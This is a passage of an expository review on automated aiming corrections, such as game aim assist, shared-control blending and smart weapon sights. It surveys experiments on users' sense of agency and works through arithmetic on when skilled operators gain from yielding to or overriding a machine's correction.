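# Automated aiming corrections and whether skilled operators accept them

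## What an automated aiming correction is

An automated aiming correction is a change that a machine makes or proposes to where a person is pointing, or to the moment of release. Mouse pointers, game controllers, robot arms and weapon sights can all use one. The wider family of systems dates to the early 1970s, according to *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a survey of the field by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026). Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory designed controls for space operations that observed an operator's inputs, inferred the task and acted on the inference. Such help often improves the result, but it can also make the operator feel less in charge, and it occasionally steers toward something the operator didn't choose.

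*I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (Coyle, Moore and colleagues, 2012) describes a task in which a program helps people aim a mouse pointer. Each person chose one of two green discs, one to the left and one to the right, and moved the pointer toward it. The discs were 35 pixels across and 810 pixels from the starting point. Each time the mouse registered a new position, the program pulled the pointer some way toward the nearest disc. The study compared three strengths of pull with no pull at all. At the two weaker strengths, the program helped only while the hand was moving. At the strongest, once the pointer had left the start area, it continued to the disc by itself even if the hand stopped.

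At the weaker strengths, the person and the program both produce the movement. This is shared control, in which a person and a machine influence the same action at the same time. Under traded control they take turns, and the strongest setting comes close to that. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) defines shared control more narrowly. It requires a task that either party could carry out alone under ideal circumstances, and it excludes warnings and decision aids because they inform the person without acting. By that definition, a sight that only draws a suggested aim point delivers an aiming correction without shared control.

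### Where a machine can enter

In an aimed action, a person chooses a target, chooses a point on it (or ahead of it, if it is moving), brings the pointer or barrel there, and releases. A machine can intervene at several stages, and what an operator who disagrees can do about it depends a good deal on the stage.

In the mildest form of automated aiming correction, a sight computes where the shot should go and displays a mark, and the operator does everything else by hand. The operator can easily ignore the mark, although it may still influence their choice.

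Another kind of correction pulls the player's aim toward a target, as in the mouse task. Console games often use it because thumbsticks aim less precisely than a mouse. *Player Balancing for First-Person Shooter Games* (Vicencio-Moreira, 2016) describes two common versions: target gravity, which nudges the crosshair toward an opponent, and sticky targets, which slow the crosshair while it passes over one. Both have known faults. Gravity may drag the crosshair to an opponent the player was not aiming at. With sticky targets, a player who pushes harder against the slowdown can overshoot when the crosshair leaves the slow zone.

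A machine can also help through haptic guidance, which the operator feels as forces or vibrations through the control or on the body. One example is a steering wheel on which driver and car both exert force. Abbink and colleagues contrast haptic guidance with input mixing, in which the machine alters the command after it leaves the operator's hand. A driver feels the wheel turn and can yield or resist at once, but with input mixing, an operator may notice the machine's change only by watching the pointer. Abbink and colleagues make it a design axiom that each party should directly perceive how the other is shaping its intent, without waiting to see the outcome.

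A program can also correct aim by ignoring an operator's mistaken inputs instead of adding movement of its own. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015), 17 students steered a moving dot into a square with two keys, and each brief press turned the dot by 10 degrees. In half of the trials, whenever the dot was heading within 90 degrees of the square, the program ignored any press that would have turned the dot away. Nobody had told the students that the computer was helping.

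Some corrections delay the shot without changing the aim. After the operator presses the trigger, the mechanism waits to fire until the sight crosses the computed point. This helps an operator who has an unsteady hand and intends to hit the same target, but it stops an operator from firing immediately at a different point. Games can also correct a shot after the player presses the trigger, which Vicencio-Moreira calls bullet magnetism. The program measures how close the line of the shot passes to an opponent. Within a set distance, it redirects the shot to the opponent's centre; somewhat farther out, it bends the shot only part of the way. The crosshair doesn't move, and the player can't correct a shot that bends toward the wrong opponent.

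Finally, the program can take over the aiming. When the player presses a key, Vicencio-Moreira's target lock selects the nearest opponent and turns the player's view until the crosshair rests on that opponent's head. Turning to a stationary opponent 90 degrees away took about half a second at the weakest setting and 0.15 seconds at the strongest.

### The blending rule

Much of the engineering literature reduces pulling to one line of arithmetic. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give it in its usual form, a weighted sum:

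command = (1 − α) × human + α × machine

The assistance level, α, is the weight given to the machine's command relative to the person's. It runs from 0 (no help) to 1 (full machine control). The quantities in the sum can be positions, velocities or forces. In *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (2025), a participant learned to move a cursor through a brain-computer interface, a device that turns brain activity into commands. At a level of 1.0 the computer moved the cursor without the participant's input, and at 0 the participant had full control. Hagenow and colleagues sorted 195 robotics papers from 2020 to 2024 by method and put 32 under input blending.

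Suppose the commands are positions, the person is pointing 12 pixels to the right of the target, and α is 0.5. If the machine has identified the right target, it commands position 0, and the result is 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 0 = 6, which halves the error. If the machine has instead picked an object 40 pixels to the left of the target, the result is 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × (−40) = −14. The pointer lands 14 pixels to the left of the target, which is worse than with no help. The error is this small only because the wrong object is on the opposite side from the person's own error and partly cancels it. If the object were 40 pixels to the right, the pointer would land 26 pixels off.

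With the same numbers, a correction can reduce the average error while increasing the error in particular cases. If the machine has the right target with probability p, and otherwise locks on to the object at the left, the average error is 6p + 14(1 − p). This is less than the unaided error of 12 when p exceeds one quarter, so a machine that is wrong most of the time can still improve this person's average.

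An expert gains less from the same machine. If the expert is only 3 pixels off, a correction toward the right target reduces the error to 1.5 pixels, a gain of 1.5, while a correction toward the wrong one increases it to 18.5. The machine has to be right about 91 percent of the time for the expert to break even. These figures are invented, but the asymmetry is general. A skilled operator has little error left for the machine to remove, and just as much to lose from a wrong lock as a less skilled one.

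A single calculation overstates the machine's control over the outcome, because a real pointer updates many times a second and the person can see it drifting and push back. In the example, where the machine has locked onto the wrong target and α = 0.5, the person would have to aim at a point 40 pixels to the right of the intended target to hold the pointer on it. That is possible with a slow cursor but much harder with a shot taken in a fraction of a second.

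α can also vary. In *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) let it rise with the robot's confidence, which increased as the user's arm got closer to the object the robot was heading for. A timid version levelled off before taking control away from the user, while an aggressive version took control as soon as confidence passed a minimum. Distance proved a weak measure of confidence when they asked eight students to reach for the farther of two objects while the robot headed for the nearer one, because closeness then counted as evidence for the wrong object. Tasks in which the robot had the wrong object took 30.1 seconds longer than the others. In a later paper, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), they concluded that α should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user.

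### Two kinds of disagreement

Both halves of the pixel example involve a conflict, meaning that the machine commands something the person did not. When the machine moves the pointer from 12 pixels to 6 pixels off the target the person wanted, it works toward the person's goal but corrects how the person carries it out. This is called an execution conflict. In a judgement conflict, the machine acts on a different answer about the right target, aim point or moment, or about whether to act at all, as when it locks on the object at the left.

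The blending rule combines two numbers into a third in the same way whether they differ because of a shaky hand or a different choice of target. Some systems are designed to distinguish these cases. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) had a robot check whether any goal on its list could explain the user's input, and hand back control if none could. This handles a goal missing from the list, but it would not obviously detect when a user's movements happen to fit the wrong goal on the list.

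In a judgement conflict, it is also unclear whether the operator or the machine is right. The operator may have noticed something the sensors missed, or may be about to hit the wrong thing. Experiments have often avoided this issue. Coyle and colleagues, for example, designed their task so that the program was extremely unlikely to misread which disc the person wanted. Separate evidence is needed on what happens when the machine overrules the operator's judgement.

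### Control, and what operators do with it

Coyle and colleagues distinguish controlling an action from feeling that one controlled it. A person controls an action to the extent that their commands determine what happens. The sense of agency is the feeling of causing and controlling one's actions and their effects, as when a person clicks on a disc and thinks "I did that." Researchers either ask people to rate this feeling or infer it from indirect measures.

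Actual and perceived control can move in opposite directions. In the dot-steering experiment, the program reduced the students' control by ignoring some of their key presses. Yet they rated their control higher in the assisted trials when the dot responded after 400 or 700 milliseconds. At the shortest delay, 100 milliseconds, the help made no detectable difference to their ratings or their speed. Performance scores can also mislead. *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) points out that a robot arm may reach its target because the assistance dominated the movement, which raises the task score but leaves the user's contribution unclear.

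Four more words, which people mix up in everyday speech, describe the operator's side. Trust is the operator's belief that the machine will help in a situation where it could fail. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude and gives the example of pilots who trusted an autopilot and did not step in even as it crashed their Airbus A320. Reliance is how far the operator's behaviour depends on the machine. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it, since an operator may trust a device but have no time to switch it on.

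Acceptance is willingness to have the machine's help and to let a given correction stand, which good results do not guarantee. In *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), a study of people steering a robot in simulation, participants called one form of assistance "too aggressive" and rated it much less safe than unassisted driving, although the collision rates were similar. An override is an operator's action that cancels or overpowers the correction, such as pulling the mouse away from a disc that is drawing the pointer in. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, express the tendency to override as the probability that a human takes control when the machine has not offered it. They use this probability as one input to a model and leave measuring it in real operators to later work. How much force or effort an override should take is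 a separate design problem.

Operators who don't override a correction have often accepted it, but some didn't notice it or had no time to cancel it. For example, if a player's bullet has already bent toward the wrong opponent, the lack of an override doesn't mean the player accepted the correction.

### The question

When a correction improves results on average, do skilled operators let it stand in the cases where they disagree with it, and should they?

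Whether an operator should give way to the machine depends on how often the machine is right when the two disagree, and an overall accuracy figure can hide that completely. If an operator takes a hundred shots, the two might have the same target in ninety of them, and the machine steadies the aim every time. In the other ten they have different targets, and the operator is right in six and the machine in four. The correction may look excellent over the whole hundred, but the operator would still do better to overrule it in all ten disagreements than to give way in all ten.

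Answering the first half of the question takes an experiment with skilled operators, real aiming and real disagreement, and few experiments have all three. The mouse task had real aiming, but its participants were recruited through a university bulletin board, and the program almost never misjudged their intent. Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment produced real disagreement, but its participants were students using a robot to reach for objects. Some robotics studies include experts, but most of these are small. Among the papers Hagenow and colleagues surveyed, 41 had fewer than two participants, and the rest had a median of ten.

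## What assistance does to the feeling of control

In most experiments on computer help and the feeling of control, the person and the program aim for the same target, and researchers vary how strongly the program helps. Even in this simpler setting, without real disagreement over the target, the results conflict. As the help increases, people feel less in control in some experiments and more in control in others. The conflict comes partly from how researchers measure the feeling and partly from what the program takes over.

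### Two accounts of agency

According to the comparator model in psychology, the sense of agency comes from the system that controls movement. As a person moves a mouse to the left, the brain predicts what the hand will feel and the eyes will see, and compares the prediction with what arrives. A match makes the movement feel like the person's own. A pointer that veers right, or responds half a second late, produces a mismatch and weakens that feeling. If the model is right, even a useful correction weakens the sense of agency somewhat whenever the pointer does something the hand did not command.

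The other account holds that people infer authorship afterwards. Someone who meant to hit a disc, moved the mouse and then sees the pointer on the disc concludes that they put it there. People can make this inference even about someone else's movements. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) recounts an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Wegner in which participants wore a smock and kept their arms at their sides while an experimenter behind them reached forward through the sleeves. Participants reported some control over the experimenter's arms, particularly when they heard instructions announcing the next movement. On this account, a helpful correction could raise the sense of agency because it brings the outcome closer to what the person intended.

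Many researchers now combine the two. Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen separated a feeling of agency, which arises during the action without reflection, from a judgement of agency, which a person makes when they stop to consider who caused what. Moore and Fletcher proposed that people weigh several cues by how reliable each one currently is. Signals from the hand are informative when a pointer responds at once, so a mismatch is easy to notice. If the pointer responds late, those signals are of little use, and people rely more on how well the task went.

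### Ratings, binding and interval estimates

The simplest way to measure agency is to ask people to rate it, but ratings may capture more than the judgement of agency. *Sense of Agency and User Experience* (Bergström, Knibbe and colleagues, 2022) compared a button, a touchpad and a sensor that registered taps on the user's own arm. On a measure based on perceived time, tapping the arm gave a stronger sense of agency than using either device. But when people played a simple game with the same inputs, their ratings of control did not differ between arm and button, and they performed better with the button. The researchers concluded that other parts of the experience affect ratings of control. Good performance may be one of these influences.

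Intentional binding, the time-based measure of the feeling of control, is the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer in time than they are. When someone presses a button and a beep follows, they typically perceive the press as later than it was and the beep as earlier. If a magnetic pulse to the brain or a string tied to the finger causes the press instead, the interval tends to seem longer than it was.

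Coyle and colleagues brought the method into research on computer interfaces. Their participants watched a small clock whose single hand went round every 2,560 milliseconds, and reported where the hand stood when they pressed a button or heard a beep. Each person did this for a press with no beep, a beep with no press, and each of the two events when the press caused the beep 250 milliseconds later. The averages for 18 people give a worked example, with positive numbers meaning "later than it really happened":

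- People placed a press with no beep at −4.10 ms and a press that caused a beep at +2.71 ms. The press therefore moved toward the beep by 2.71 − (−4.10) = 6.81 ms.
- They placed a beep with no press at +16.46 ms and a beep that they caused at −19.64 ms. The beep therefore moved toward the press by 16.46 − (−19.64) = 36.10 ms.

When people caused the beep by pressing a button, total binding was about 43 ms, meaning the 250 ms gap felt that much shorter. When they tapped their own arm instead, binding was about 109 ms. Individual scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 67 ms for the button.

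The clock method is slow and occupies the eyes, so it is poorly suited to aiming tasks. Interval estimation is quicker. The person performs an action and guesses, in milliseconds, how long the effect took to follow. If the real delay was 400 ms and the guess is 370, the error is −30. Researchers interpret a lower signed error as a stronger sense of agency. Coyle and colleagues consider this method less robust than the clock method, and better suited to comparing conditions than to measuring binding in any one of them.

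A more basic objection is that binding may reflect perceived causality and have little to do with agency. If people perceive any two events they take to be cause and effect as closer together in time, binding should also appear when someone else acts. Bergström and colleagues cite two experiments that found binding for actions participants only watched, and several that found no correlation between binding and ratings of control.

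Recent experiments by Didion and colleagues add to the doubt. In the second, run online, a participant pressed a key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and a game character moved that way to win or lose ten points. Sometimes the participant chose the direction with an arrow key, and sometimes they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. Estimates from 47 people showed binding between the key press and the voice, but none between the voice and the character's movement. Who chose the direction made no detectable difference to either estimate, but it made a large difference to the ratings. People mostly said they had caused the movement when they had chosen the direction, and mostly denied it when the computer had.

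The claim that people had no immediate feeling of agency over the movement is weaker than it looks. Didion and colleagues analysed the errors left after removing the effect of the interval's length, and these residuals average zero over the whole data set by construction. The residuals can therefore show that binding was stronger for the first interval than for the second, but not that the second had none. Didion and colleagues do note that the raw errors in their first experiment gave a similar pattern. The finding about choice doesn't depend on whether the second interval had any binding. It matters more for aiming, because a time-based measure that can't detect who chose the direction might also fail to detect that a machine chose the target.

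Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an online artificial partner*, found that working with an artificial partner raised implicit measures of the sense of agency but lowered explicit ones. A statement that some form of help "reduces agency" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used. An operator deciding whether to switch a correction off presumably acts on something closer to the explicit judgement, but that is a guess.

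### The target-gravity experiment

Coyle and colleagues used interval estimation in the mouse task with two green discs. Hitting a disc caused a beep after 150, 400 or 700 milliseconds, and participants estimated the delay. Each person did 36 trials at each of four levels of help. The analysis covers 24 people, one for every possible order of the four levels.

The program calculates its pull toward the nearest disc separately for the horizontal and vertical directions. One setting controls how many pixels the program can add at each update, and the researchers set it to 3, 6 or 9 for mild, medium and high help. A second setting, kept at 800, controls how the pull changes with distance to the disc. Target gravity adds to the hand's movement without reducing it, so these numbers are not values of the weight α in the blending rule.

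| Level of help | Setting | Mean estimation error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | off | −16.78 ms | 70.70 ms |
| Mild | 3 | −16.32 ms | 82.03 ms |
| Medium | 6 | 9.93 ms | 85.92 ms |
| High | 9 | 4.53 ms | 79.54 ms |

The real delays averaged 417 ms, so people's guesses averaged about 400 ms with no help or mild help, and about 427 ms with medium help. Coyle and colleagues concluded that a computer can help up to a point without reducing the user's sense of agency, but that help beyond this point reduces it. They suggested that assisted interfaces in general may have such a "tipping point or sweet spot".

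The statistical evidence for this is weak. The overall test gave F(3,69) = 2.74 and p = 0.05, at the conventional threshold for significance. The follow-up tests compared only neighbouring levels, and of these only the difference between mild and medium help was significant (p < 0.01). The paper reports no direct test of medium or high help against no help. The average error was also slightly lower at high help than at medium, so the data do not show agency falling steadily as help increases.

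The change from negative to positive errors is only weak evidence that participants went from feeling in control to not feeling in control. The researchers had told them that the delays ranged from 50 to 950 ms. The middle of that range, 500 ms, is well above the real average, so people who drifted toward the middle when unsure would overestimate whether or not they felt in control. The delay they were estimating also began when the pointer hit the disc, after the help had finished. The measure therefore concerns whether people felt that they had caused the beep, and only indirectly whether they felt that they had steered the pointer.

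A more important limit on applying this result elsewhere is that the program almost never misidentified anyone's choice. It only had to tell left from right, and the first part of the movement settled that. The feeling of control therefore dropped at medium help even though the machine almost always had the right target. The finding that mild help doesn't reduce the feeling of control also comes from this near-perfect accuracy, so it is weak evidence about a weapon sight or a game that sometimes pulls toward the wrong target. Coyle and colleagues proposed a later experiment in which the system would misinterpret the user, to measure how much control the user feels and how long the feeling takes to recover.

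### Experiments in which help raised felt control

In the dot-steering experiment by Wen and colleagues, students rated their control higher when the program ignored their wrong key presses, provided the dot responded slowly. The program ignored 31.5 percent of the presses at the shortest delay, 43.5 percent at the middle one and 50.4 percent at the longest. Only one of the 17 students noticed that the program was ignoring many commands when the dot was already heading for the square.

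Wen and colleagues explain this by proposing that people expect to do well when they are in control, and so take doing well as a sign that they are in control. Consistent with this explanation, a statistical model of the ratings found that the help had no direct effect on felt control (a coefficient of 0.00) and a modest effect through better performance (0.13). The experimenters acknowledge that the model cannot prove that performance caused the ratings, because they measured both without manipulating either.

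Their data also support the comparator model. With help and a 400 ms delay, the students performed about as well as they did without help at a 100 ms delay, or better, but they rated their control lower. The longer delay weakened their feeling of control, and good performance did not restore it.

Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, varied the amount of help over a wider range. Participants used a joystick to keep a thin cursor at the centre of a wide bar that slid unpredictably from side to side and changed width. The program reduced the distance between the cursor and the centre by a fixed percentage, which is the blending rule with a machine whose answer is always correct. With 33 percent automation, α is 0.33, and a person who is 100 pixels off sees the cursor 67 pixels off. With 90 percent, they see it 10 pixels off. In two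 other conditions, the program enlarged the error by 33 or 66 percent.

Thirty people took part in each of two experiments. After every trial they rated, on seven-point scales, how much control they had felt over the cursor and how well they had done. Felt control was higher at 33 percent automation than in fully manual tracking. At 66, 80, 85 and 90 percent the researchers could not distinguish it from manual tracking, and at 95 and 100 percent it was lower. The heavier of the two hindrances also lowered it. These comparisons suggest a gain at low levels of automation that had stopped growing by 66 percent, and a clear loss only near full automation. That is a flatter curve than Ueda and colleagues describe in their summary, which says that agency rises with automation and starts to decline beyond 90 percent.

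Help that people can feel in their hands may also raise their sense of agency. Kille, Hagemann and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Variability in Human–Machine Interaction Experience*, had 41 people hold the end of a robot arm and move it between four points as quickly and accurately as they could. The robot added its own push once the person had begun to push. One version kept everyone to much the same path, and the other allowed more freedom until the arm neared the target. Both cut the average error at the end of the movement from 2.35 centimetres to 0.7 or less, and the time to settle on the target from 2.64 seconds to about 1.7. On a 13-item questionnaire with a seven-point scale, the average agency score was 4.82 without help, 5.35 with the stricter version and 5.46 with the freer one.

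### Why the results differ

Credit for success explains a good deal of this. In all three experiments, help that improved the result went with higher ratings of control, at least in some conditions. Ueda and colleagues asked about both control and performance, and their results suggest that people were not only rating their performance under another name, although some of the spillover that Bergström and colleagues describe remains possible. In the second experiment, participants rated their performance highest and their control lowest under full automation. People can evidently recognize that things are going well without taking the credit. Similarly, in the game by Didion and colleagues, when the computer chose the direction at random and the move won points, people still mostly denied having caused it. Success seems to raise felt control only when people can believe that their own actions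 produced it.

The help may have worked because nobody noticed it. Neither Wen and colleagues nor Ueda and colleagues told participants that a program was helping. Ueda and colleagues also hid the cursor for the first five seconds of each trial so that participants wouldn't see it move before they touched the joystick. Participants who didn't suspect any help had no reason to credit anyone but themselves. If this were the whole explanation, the results would have little relevance to skilled operators, who normally know what their equipment does.

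Several findings suggest that people can take credit for help they know about. Ueda and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura, who told participants about the assistance and still found that it raised their sense of agency. Wen and colleagues cite work by Metcalfe and Greene, in which people's sense of control followed their score in a game even when they knew that lenient rules had improved the score. In the target-gravity experiment, participants' comments after each block indicated they could tell mild help from no help, but their interval estimates hardly changed. Kille and colleagues gave their modes neutral labels, but participants had their hands on the robot as it pushed. None of these experiments had participants watch a system move their aim off the thing they chose, which is a different experience from knowing that the system helps in general.

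Coyle and colleagues and Ueda and colleagues both support the idea of a threshold, but at very different levels of assistance. In the mouse task, the feeling of control dropped between two intermediate strengths of pull. In the joystick task, it dropped when less than a tenth of the person's error was left on the screen. The numbers are on different scales and come from different measures, so averaging them would not give a meaningful recommended level.

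Ueda and colleagues explain their threshold with the comparator model. Even under heavy automation, people roughly knew where the joystick should be putting the cursor. As the help increased, their hands strayed further from the target while the cursor stayed on it, until the gap became too large to overlook. The researchers expect the threshold to depend on the equipment. The pilot of a tanker, which responds slowly and unpredictably, might not notice a mismatch until automation exceeds 90 percent. By the same reasoning, the threshold should be lower for the precise, familiar instruments that skilled operators tend to use, though these experiments didn't test that.

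The task also gave people reason to think that their movements counted. The cursor vanished if they stopped moving the joystick for more than a second, and they had practised without automation. Some of the control they felt at 90 percent was probably an illusion that the procedure helped to create.

Other recent experiments found no range in which assistance could increase without reducing people's sense of agency. *Swarm UIs* (Jobert, Korghlou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine levels of assistance in interfaces made up of many moving modules. Agency fell as assistance increased, whether the task was easy or hard. In *SoftNash* (2025), agency ratings were lowest when a machine guided the person's movement stiffly, and rose as the guidance softened.

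Some of the difference may come from how badly people do the task without help. The dot-steering program raised felt control only when the dot responded late. In the robot experiment, participants pushed a simulated 50-kilogram mass and missed by more than two centimetres without help. In both cases, the help made a hard-to-control object easier to control, and someone who already has good control has less to gain. Jobert and colleagues found that difficulty did not matter, which counts against a general rule of this kind, though the difficulty in their task may have had a different source.

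People's sense of agency seems to depend more on what the program takes over than on how much it helps. Ueda and colleagues describe a flight-simulator experiment by Berberian and colleagues (2012) in which participants avoided a collision by choosing a new heading, dialling it in with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to engage it. Ratings of agency fell as the researchers automated first the choice of heading, then the dialling, then the button. In the experiments where help raised agency, people kept control of the goal and kept moving while the machine corrected the movement. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) reviews this mixed evidence and adds that people report a stronger sense of agency when they choose among many options than when they have only one.

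This would explain why an execution conflict can leave felt control intact or even strengthen it, since the correction helps the person reach the target they chose. In a judgement conflict, the machine substitutes its own choice, much like the automated heading or the random direction in the game, both of which came with low ratings. It is plausible that a judgement conflict would also lower felt control, but the evidence comes from tasks in which the machine chose for someone who had not yet made a choice. Overturning a choice the person has already made could feel worse.

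### Archery with a vibrating cue

A recent experiment, *Feel to Aim* (Botev, Herforth and Van den Wijngaert, 2025), comes closer to real aiming. It had 28 people shoot a virtual bow while wearing forearm sleeves with small vibrating motors. The vibration grew stronger as the aim approached the centre of the target and stopped at the bullseye. Each person shot at still and moving targets, with and without the vibration. Most were experienced gamers, but about three in five were beginners in virtual reality or had never tried it. The paper does not describe them as archers.

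With still targets, arrows landed about two centimetres (13.5 percent) closer to the centre when people had the vibration. With moving targets, the improvement was about half as large and not statistically significant. Scores, which ranged from one to three points depending on where the arrow hit, did not improve significantly in either case. For still targets, the odds of a higher score were 1.55 times as great with the vibration, but the confidence interval ran from 0.88 to 2.72, so the vibration may not have improved scores. The scoring zones were wide, so an arrow could easily land two centimetres closer to the centre without scoring more points.

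People shot more accurately with the vibration, but their rounds with still targets also lasted 48 percent longer. Botev and colleagues suggest that people slowed down to use the cue. The extra time might have improved their aim even without the cue, and the experiment had no condition that gave them extra time alone. The accuracy figure also covers only the arrows that hit. With still targets, people missed slightly more often when they had the vibration, an average of 1.02 arrows per target compared with 0.69 without it, though this difference could easily be chance.

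Botev and colleagues write that some participants felt less in control with the vibration. Their questionnaire doesn't support this, because its 17 statements cover confidence, usability, immersion and physical strain, but not whether people felt that they controlled the shot. The claim rests on participants' comments, which are neither quoted nor counted in the results section. It would be surprising if true, since the archers had full control. The motors gave them information but never moved their arms or altered an arrow's path. Distraction is a possible cause, since 39 percent agreed that the signals had distracted them. A fairly simple experiment could settle the matter by asking participants how much control they felt after each condition.

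The archery task, like the mouse task, is a limited test of disagreement between person and program, because both aimed for the centre of the target and the program had the centre's exact position.

### Felt control and risk-taking

Changes in felt control would matter more if they altered what operators do, such as how long they wait before releasing a shot. Chen and Zhang looked for such an effect in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (2025), which reports three experiments with students, none involving aiming. The students inflated a balloon on a screen and earned a little money with each pump, but they lost that balloon's money if it burst, and they could not know when it would. Chen and Zhang measured risk-taking by the number of pumps on balloons that did not burst.

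In the first experiment, 55 students averaged 17.0 pumps when they pumped by hand and 14.8 when the computer pumped and they only decided when to stop. In the second, the computer did all the pumping after the start, and Chen and Zhang varied how much control the student had over the start, from choosing both the moment and the key to having the balloon begin to inflate by itself. Average ratings of control on a seven-point scale fell from 5.12 to 3.77 across the four levels. Risk-taking also fell, from 21.7 pumps when the computer dictated only which key to press to 20.5 when it did everything. In a statistical analysis, the change in felt control accounted for the whole effect of automation on risk-taking.

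The difference in pumps is small and may only reflect how long students took to reach the space bar. The computer pumped every tenth of a second, so a difference of 1.2 pumps is a difference of 0.12 seconds in when students pressed the space bar to stop. Students who had just pressed a different key to start the balloon may have needed a moment to move to the space bar, while those with nothing to press could have kept a finger on it. The timing of the ratings is also a problem for the analysis, because students rated their control after each balloon, when they already knew how much they had earned. Holding on longer and winning more might have made them feel in control, which would reverse the direction of cause that Chen and Zhang propose.

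The third experiment varied how dependable a warning was by having it appear for 80, 50 or 20 percent of the balloons. The screen showed the percentage before each balloon. Students reported more control with the most dependable warnings than with the least dependable (3.91 against 3.46), and pumped more (37.4 times against 32.5). Automating the start of the action, by contrast, went with less felt control. Chen and Zhang suggest that automation at the start interferes with people's intentions, while a dependable warning helps them predict the effects of their actions.

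The extra pumping may not have depended on any change in how much control students felt. Warnings appeared at about half of a balloon's capacity, which students could learn with practice. Students who had learned it knew from a warning that the balloon could take roughly as many pumps again. Warnings came on four out of five balloons, so pumping for longer was a good use of the information.

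## Correcting a slip and overruling a judgement

In the tasks described so far, the machine rarely acted against a choice the person had already made. When it does, the operator has to decide whether to let the correction stand. A sensible decision depends on what the two disagree about and how often each is right when they do.

### Four disagreements

An automated correction can conflict with an operator's hand movement, aim point, choice of target, or decision whether to act. Suppose a marksman's rifle has a sight that can shift the point of aim. If a breath lifts the crosshair and the machine lowers it again, it corrects only the movement. If the marksman aims at the centre of the target and the machine aims higher to allow for distance, it changes the marksman's chosen aim point. The machine may also shift the aim to a neighbouring target, or hold back a shot that the marksman has decided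 to take.

A disagreement about movement is an execution conflict, and the others are judgement conflicts. One way to tell them apart is to imagine freezing the action and showing the operator the correction. An operator whose hand slipped would say they were trying to point at the corrected position, while one who had made a judgement would say they meant to point where they did. Some of the latter might change their minds, but the machine would still have overruled their judgement before they agreed. Nobody can freeze a real shot, so the machine has to infer from the movement what the operator intended, and it can mistake a judgement for a slip or the reverse.

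This can easily happen when an expert shoots in a crosswind. The expert aims off, pointing to one side so that the wind carries the bullet onto the target. If the wind will push the bullet 20 centimetres to the right, the expert aims 20 centimetres to the left. A machine that ignores wind cannot distinguish this from a novice's poor aim. If it pulls the aim halfway back to the centre, the bullet lands 10 centimetres to the right, and if it pulls the aim all the way back, the bullet lands 20 centimetres to the right. Anyone who measured only the distance from the crosshair to the centre would conclude that the machine had helped.

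The case changes if the machine does allow for wind but calculates a drift of 15 centimetres. Then its estimate of the wind's strength differs from the expert's. The machine may have a better instrument at the rifle, while the expert may have seen grass moving near the target, and it isn't obvious which estimate should be used.

A machine could partly distinguish slips from deliberate choices by how the aim changes over time. Tremor moves the aim around a point, while a deliberate offset usually stays steady, so the machine could treat a steady offset as intended. However, some faults are also steady, such as a habit of dragging the rifle to one side while squeezing the trigger.

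A slip can also look like a choice of target. A player who means to hit the opponent on the left may overshoot and point at the one on the right. Pulling the crosshair back changes which opponent it rests on, but it carries out the player's decision. Some sights delay the shot until they cross the computed point. If the operator presses the trigger and then changes their mind during that delay, the machine carries out a judgement the operator no longer holds.

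People also hold some parts of a judgement more firmly than others. In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) studied air traffic controllers, who keep aircraft a safe distance apart. The controllers dealt with the same pair of converging aircraft four times without knowing it was the same pair. They were consistent about the broad plan, such as whether to steer one aircraft in front of the other or behind it, but not about details such as the exact heading. A machine that changed the heading by a few degrees might only be doing what the same controller would have done on another day, but if it sent the aircraft in front instead of behind, it would be overruling the controller's decision.

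### The argument for yielding

A simple argument says that operators should give way in judgement conflicts:

1. The machine is more accurate than the operator on average.
2. Therefore, when the two disagree, the machine is more likely to be right.
3. Therefore, the operator should yield whenever they disagree.

Suppose there are two possible targets. The operator picks the right one 80 percent of the time and the machine 90 percent, and their errors are independent, so knowing that one is wrong gives no information about the other. Out of 100 shots, on average:

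| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator right | 72 | 8 |
| Operator wrong | 18 | 2 |

The operator and the machine disagree on 26 shots, and the machine is right on 18 of those, or about 69 percent. This is well below its overall rate of 90 percent because most of its successes come on shots that the operator also gets right.

The second claim follows from the first as long as both accuracy figures describe the same decisions. Shots on which the machine and the operator are both right, or both wrong, can't put either ahead. The machine's ten-point lead must therefore come from the disagreements, whether or not the errors are independent. In those, the machine is right 18 times to the operator's 8.

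The step to the third claim is weaker because operators can also decide case by case whether to yield. An operator who always yields scores 90 percent, and one who never yields scores 80. Suppose another yields in 80 percent of the disagreements in which the machine is right and overrides it in 70 percent of those in which it is wrong. Their score is 72 + (0.8 × 18) + (0.7 × 8) = 92. This operator does better than one who always yields, despite choosing targets less accurately than the machine and sometimes overruling it when it is right.

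The advantage is easy to lose. In disagreements, the machine is right 2.25 times as often as the operator (18 ÷ 8), so overriding raises the score only if the operator's override rate is more than 2.25 times as high when the machine is wrong as when it is right. In the example, the rates are 70 and 20 percent, a ratio of 3.5. If the operator overrode the machine in only 40 percent of the cases where it was wrong, the score would drop to 89.6, slightly below the score for always yielding.

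### Where the argument fails

The first claim is often based on how close the shots land. That distance depends partly on how well the machine steadies the aim, so it can't show whether the machine or the operator is better at choosing targets.

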